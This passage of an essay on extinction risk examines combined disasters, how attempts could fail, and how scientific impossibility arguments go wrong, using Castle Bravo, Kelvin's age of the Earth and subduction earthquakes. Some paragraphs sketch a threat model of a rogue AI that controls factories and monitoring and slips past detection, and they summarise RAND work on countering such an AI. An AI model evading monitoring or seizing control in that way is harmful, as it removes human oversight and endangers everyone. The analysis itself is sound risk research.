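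### Combining disasters

Scientists worked out most natural limits by considering accidents, or one cause at a time. The virulence trade-off, for example, assumes that germs evolve naturally. An adversary can concentrate on the case where a limit is weakest.

A list of natural limits is less reassuring than each item on it. Suppose there were ten possible ways to kill everyone, and scientists were 95 percent sure that nature ruled out each one. If the arguments were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 40 percent. An adversary would still have to find the mistake and have the means to exploit it.

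The RAND report acknowledges that an adversary could also combine several methods. It suggests that an engineered disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived.

Suppose two disasters would each leave one person in 1,000 alive. Either one alone would leave 8 million survivors. If surviving one made no difference to a person's chance of surviving the other, the two together would leave only 8,000, close to the few thousand that Vermeer thinks the species needs.

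In practice, the same people would often survive both disasters. A remote island that grows its own food is a good place to sit out an epidemic and a poor target for a warhead. If one in ten survivors of the first disaster also survived the second, 800,000 people would be left, a hundred times as many as multiplying the death rates would give. That method therefore exaggerates the danger unless the second disaster is aimed at the survivors of the first.

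The first disaster could also make people more vulnerable to the second. The RAND report warns that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild, because a small population without a functioning society might not withstand the next natural catastrophe. Calculations of how many people would survive don't account for this. A population of 800,000 today has hospitals, stored food and neighbours who can send help, but 800,000 survivors might have none of these.

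### How an attempt could fail

A plan with more parts has more ways to go wrong. The online essay *Extinction Attacks* points out that an adversary couldn't properly rehearse killing the whole human race. A pathogen meant to kill billions might kill hundreds of millions because its designers had misjudged the biology. That catastrophe would alert the survivors. The essay adds that an attack takes many steps, and people might detect and respond to any of them.

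If a plan had 12 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working unnoticed, the whole plan would have a 28 percent chance of working unnoticed. That assumes the adversary gets only one attempt. If a plan had only a 5 percent chance of working and nobody noticed the failures, 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. Detection matters mainly because it can prevent further attempts. The need to complete many steps unnoticed offers much less protection against an AI that already controls the factories and the monitoring.

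ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that extinction would also require humanity to be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it adequately. He thinks some possible catastrophes are so large that this is currently the case.

RAND has since studied how governments might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants advised the US government during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The first two would also damage systems that people depend on, so catching a dangerous AI before it spread would be far better.

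In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These measures would help whether the threat came from AI or from people. He opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, and says a shutdown would make sense only if people didn't care much about AI's benefits. That doesn't follow, because someone could care a lot about the benefits and still accept a delay to make extinction less likely. The length of delay worth accepting depends on the size of the risk, which RAND's team did not try to estimate.

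## How proofs of impossibility go wrong

An adversary trying to get around nature's limits would do best to find one that scientists had calculated wrongly. Able scientists have declared things impossible and been wrong, in one famous case by a factor of more than a hundred. Anyone who relies on a limit argument therefore needs some idea of how likely it is to contain an error, and whether an error would change the conclusion.

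### The chance that the argument is unsound

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

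where P(X|A) is the chance of X given A. The report estimates P(X|A) and leaves out everything after the plus sign.

In one example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

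If a report's argument shows that a disaster is impossible, then P(X|A), the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound, is zero. The overall probability still depends on the chance that the argument is unsound and on how likely the disaster would be in that case. This applies to the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, regardless of how its abstract is worded.

When a report estimates that a danger is close to zero, doubt about its argument nearly always raises the estimate, because there is almost no room for it to fall. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, an error could just as easily mean the danger is smaller than claimed.

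The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. In a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

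This is probably too harsh on the physicists. A mistake in their calculations about white dwarfs, for example, would not affect the reasons for expecting a black hole to evaporate. But nobody has quantified those reasons, and Ord and colleagues are right that somebody should try when the stakes are this high.

### How often scientists make mistakes

Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. A theory is general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. A calculation works out what the model implies. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

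P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are adequate. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3 percent chance.

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One estimate puts the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
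- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depend on it.
- A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results.

Small chances of error also add up. The argument that RHIC would not make dangerous strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent. That is more than a million times the yearly risk the argument was meant to establish.

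These rates are only a rough guide to the chance that a limit argument contains an error larger than its margin. Most rounding errors in a medical paper don't reverse its conclusion, and retractions miss any mistake that nobody notices. RHIC, for example, had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored the observation selection effect, but the risk was still tiny in their corrected version.

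### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of these weapons, the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Radioactive fallout covered inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

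The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. About 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. Ord and colleagues repeat this account and call the test a model failure, because the physicists understood the theory but left out an important process.

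Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and agree that its physicists treated lithium-7 very crudely before the test. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to its power, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and say the reason may never be fully understood. Bravo was probably still a model failure, though nobody knows which part of the model was wrong.

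Tripling the best estimate would have covered the error, and the people running the test had allowed for almost that much. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US government history, reports that the designers sent a message eleven days before the test giving 15 megatons as a possible upper limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already used an even higher figure to set safe distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

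The generous margin on the size of the explosion did not help the islanders, because the planners had also misjudged where the fallout would go. They thought the low-level winds were too slow to carry it to Rongelap, the atoll that worried them most, but the fallout there came from the top of the cloud, high in the stratosphere. A 7-megaton test the next month produced a cloud almost as large, so *Castle Bravo* concludes that the islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had performed as designed.

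Bravo was the first of six tests that spring. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predictions for each, in megatons:

| Test | Range predicted before Bravo | Range predicted after Bravo | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bravo | 4–8 | | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5–7 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33–2.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1–6 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1–2.5 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

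Four of the five original yield ranges were wrong. After Bravo the designers widened their ranges, and four of the five new ones were right. Koon's yield fell far below both its original and revised ranges, so the designers had been overconfident about the lower limits as well as the upper ones.

### The age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the Earth's heat to estimate its age. Mines get hotter with depth, which shows that heat is flowing out of the Earth. If the planet began as molten rock and has been cooling ever since, it must be young enough for heat to still be flowing out. Thomson's argument set a limit on the Earth's age, against geologists who believed it was much older.

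Kelvin assumed that the Earth was solid and rigid inside, so that heat could reach the surface only by conduction. If the rock started at a temperature T₀ above that of the surface, the age is

t = T₀² / (πκG²)

where G is the rise in temperature with depth and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. For example, a T₀ of 2,000 °C, a G of 36 °C per kilometre and a κ of 1.2 square millimetres per second give an age of 26 million years. Kelvin eventually settled on 20 to 40 million. The true age is about 4.5 billion.

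Ord and colleagues call Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age a theory failure, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. In *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, England, Molnar and Richter (2007) argue that this popular explanation is mistaken. They found that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer. Conduction is so slow that heat from more than about 100 kilometres down, whatever its source, would not have had time to escape in 26 million years.

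Kelvin's real mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior doesn't move. His former assistant John Perry pointed this out in 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity. If hot material inside the Earth circulates, it keeps carrying heat up to the base of the outer layer, and the surface can stay warm for far longer. The engineer John Lienhard reports that Perry assumed a solid layer 30 miles (about 50 kilometres) thick over a well-stirred interior, and calculated that the Earth was two or three billion years old. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, in American Scientist, recounts that Perry failed to persuade the scientific establishment.

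On this account, Kelvin's error was a model failure, since physicists already knew that moving fluids carry heat. It would have helped to ask, as Perry did, how the answer changes if the Earth's interior can move. A wider margin of error would hardly have helped, because the Earth is more than 110 times as old as the highest age in Kelvin's range, and few people would allow for an error that large.

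Ord and colleagues gave the wrong cause for the failures of both the Bravo and Kelvin predictions, but this does not weaken their argument. Both predictions did fail, and the paper's own mistakes are further evidence of how easily errors go unnoticed.

### The largest possible earthquake

The biggest earthquakes happen at subduction zones, where one of the plates that make up the Earth's surface slides beneath another. Some zones have produced much bigger earthquakes than others. In *Seismicity and the subduction process*, Ruff and Kanamori (1980) looked for physical features that would explain the difference, and the age of the sinking plate and the speed at which the plates converge stood out. According to *Seismic coupling and uncoupling at subduction zones*, the largest earthquakes occur where the sinking plate is young and the plates converge quickly, while zones with old, slow plates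 have few large ones.

The physical explanation was sensible. A young plate is warmer and more buoyant, so it presses harder against the plate above. Heaton and Kanamori explain that strongly coupled plates slip only in earthquakes, while weakly coupled ones mostly creep past each other harmlessly. This seemed to imply that some zones could never produce a giant earthquake.

In December 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra, where the plates converge slowly, caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people. Stein and Okal then examined whether such earthquakes need a particular combination of plate age and speed or could happen at any subduction zone. In March 2011, another magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off Japan, where the sinking plate moves fast but is more than 100 million years old.

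This was a theory failure by Ord and colleagues' broad definition, which counts accepted beliefs in a field as theory. The pattern in the data was real, but there was too little data. By 1980, instruments had recorded only three earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more, and a given zone may go centuries between such earthquakes, so a zone with none on record might still be able to produce one.

A margin wide enough to keep the rule from being wrong would have made it useless. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 releases about 45 times as much as one of magnitude 8. If planners had used the rule to cap a zone at magnitude 8, they would have needed a margin of about 45 to allow for a 9.1. With that margin, they would have had to prepare every zone capped at 8 for a magnitude 9 earthquake, and they could no longer have used the rule to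 tell which coasts were safe.

### Whether this reasoning forbids everything

If no argument is certain, it seems nobody can prove even that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out.

That works for the pencil, but not for a faintly plausible alarm. Suppose a critic describes a way for a new experiment to kill everyone, and physicists find it absurd. The critic can still say that the physicists might be wrong, and a tiny chance of eight billion deaths may look like reason enough to stop. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment about a mugger who needs only a large enough threat and no evidence.

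Part of the answer is that a small risk doesn't automatically forbid anything. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which a useful medical experiment could easily outweigh. (This leaves out future generations, whom Ord and colleagues think may matter even more.)

It also helps to ask whether a warning includes a mechanism. Johnson recalls that a physicist defending the Large Hadron Collider joked that quantum mechanics gives it a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, since the same is true of almost anything, including cigarettes turning into dynamite. The collider's critics had a specific worry that physicists can test, based on published theories about black holes.

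Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that they should accept the corrected figure of one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. But the mugger can use the same averaging, so the method is only as good as the reasons for taking the higher figure seriously.

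### Where the burden of proof lies

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The two sides of a dispute therefore do not carry equal burdens of proof. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks disputes about catastrophes should instead work like a hospital emergency room, which treats many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing a real one.

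His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had claimed to aim for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

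Price responded to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of human extinction by AI as fearmongering. He takes no position on how large the danger is, but says that anyone who dismisses it must meet a very high standard of proof. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. On this view, RAND's hypothesis about AI and extinction puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

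Price concedes that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection in general. He answers that people should listen to alarms from those with real expertise, and that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed chances of disaster are far from tiny. Expertise is a useful but imperfect filter, because the best-qualified people may have ties to the project, as they did at CERN. Claiming a high probability also doesn't establish it. Price is right that people who say a project is safe should have to prove more, but those who raise the alarm should at least have to say how the disaster would happen.

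### What makes a limit argument reliable

A limit argument can meet Price's standard if its margin is larger than the errors people plausibly make. Bravo's designers were off by a factor of 2.5 and Kelvin by more than 100. The margin needed also depends on the kind of evidence. Scientists can measure the amount of oxygen in the air directly, so a twentyfold margin is ample, but the same margin would mean much less for a quantity they can only infer from a model.

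Pessimistic inputs protect against wrong numbers, but not against a process the model leaves out. Kelvin could have used the most pessimistic value for every property of rock and still have been badly wrong about the Earth's age. Ord and colleagues therefore say that conservative estimates are not enough, and that a conclusion should also hold even if the theory or model is wrong.

The best way to become more confident that a catastrophe is impossible is to have several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise the successive arguments about black holes because each one still gives a reason to rule out a catastrophe if those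 before it fail.

People outside the project should check the work, ideally using their own methods. A magnet for the Large Hadron Collider burst during a test in 2007 after four engineering reviews had missed what the head of the American laboratory that built it called "some very simple balance of forces". The lithium-7 story lasted for decades, even inside Los Alamos, until somebody redid the calculation. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk, another argue that the danger is real, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. Johnson adds that simple arguments are safer than complex ones, because each extra choice of data or assumptions is another chance for bias.

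Finally, a method that predicts rare disasters should also predict smaller and more common ones, so that people can test it. If Bravo's designers had compared their predicted ranges with the results of several similar bombs, they would have learned how overconfident they were. Such tests are least informative when the largest events differ in kind from the small ones. A century of records contains more than a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above, and a rule could fit nearly all of them and still be wrong about the next magnitude 9.
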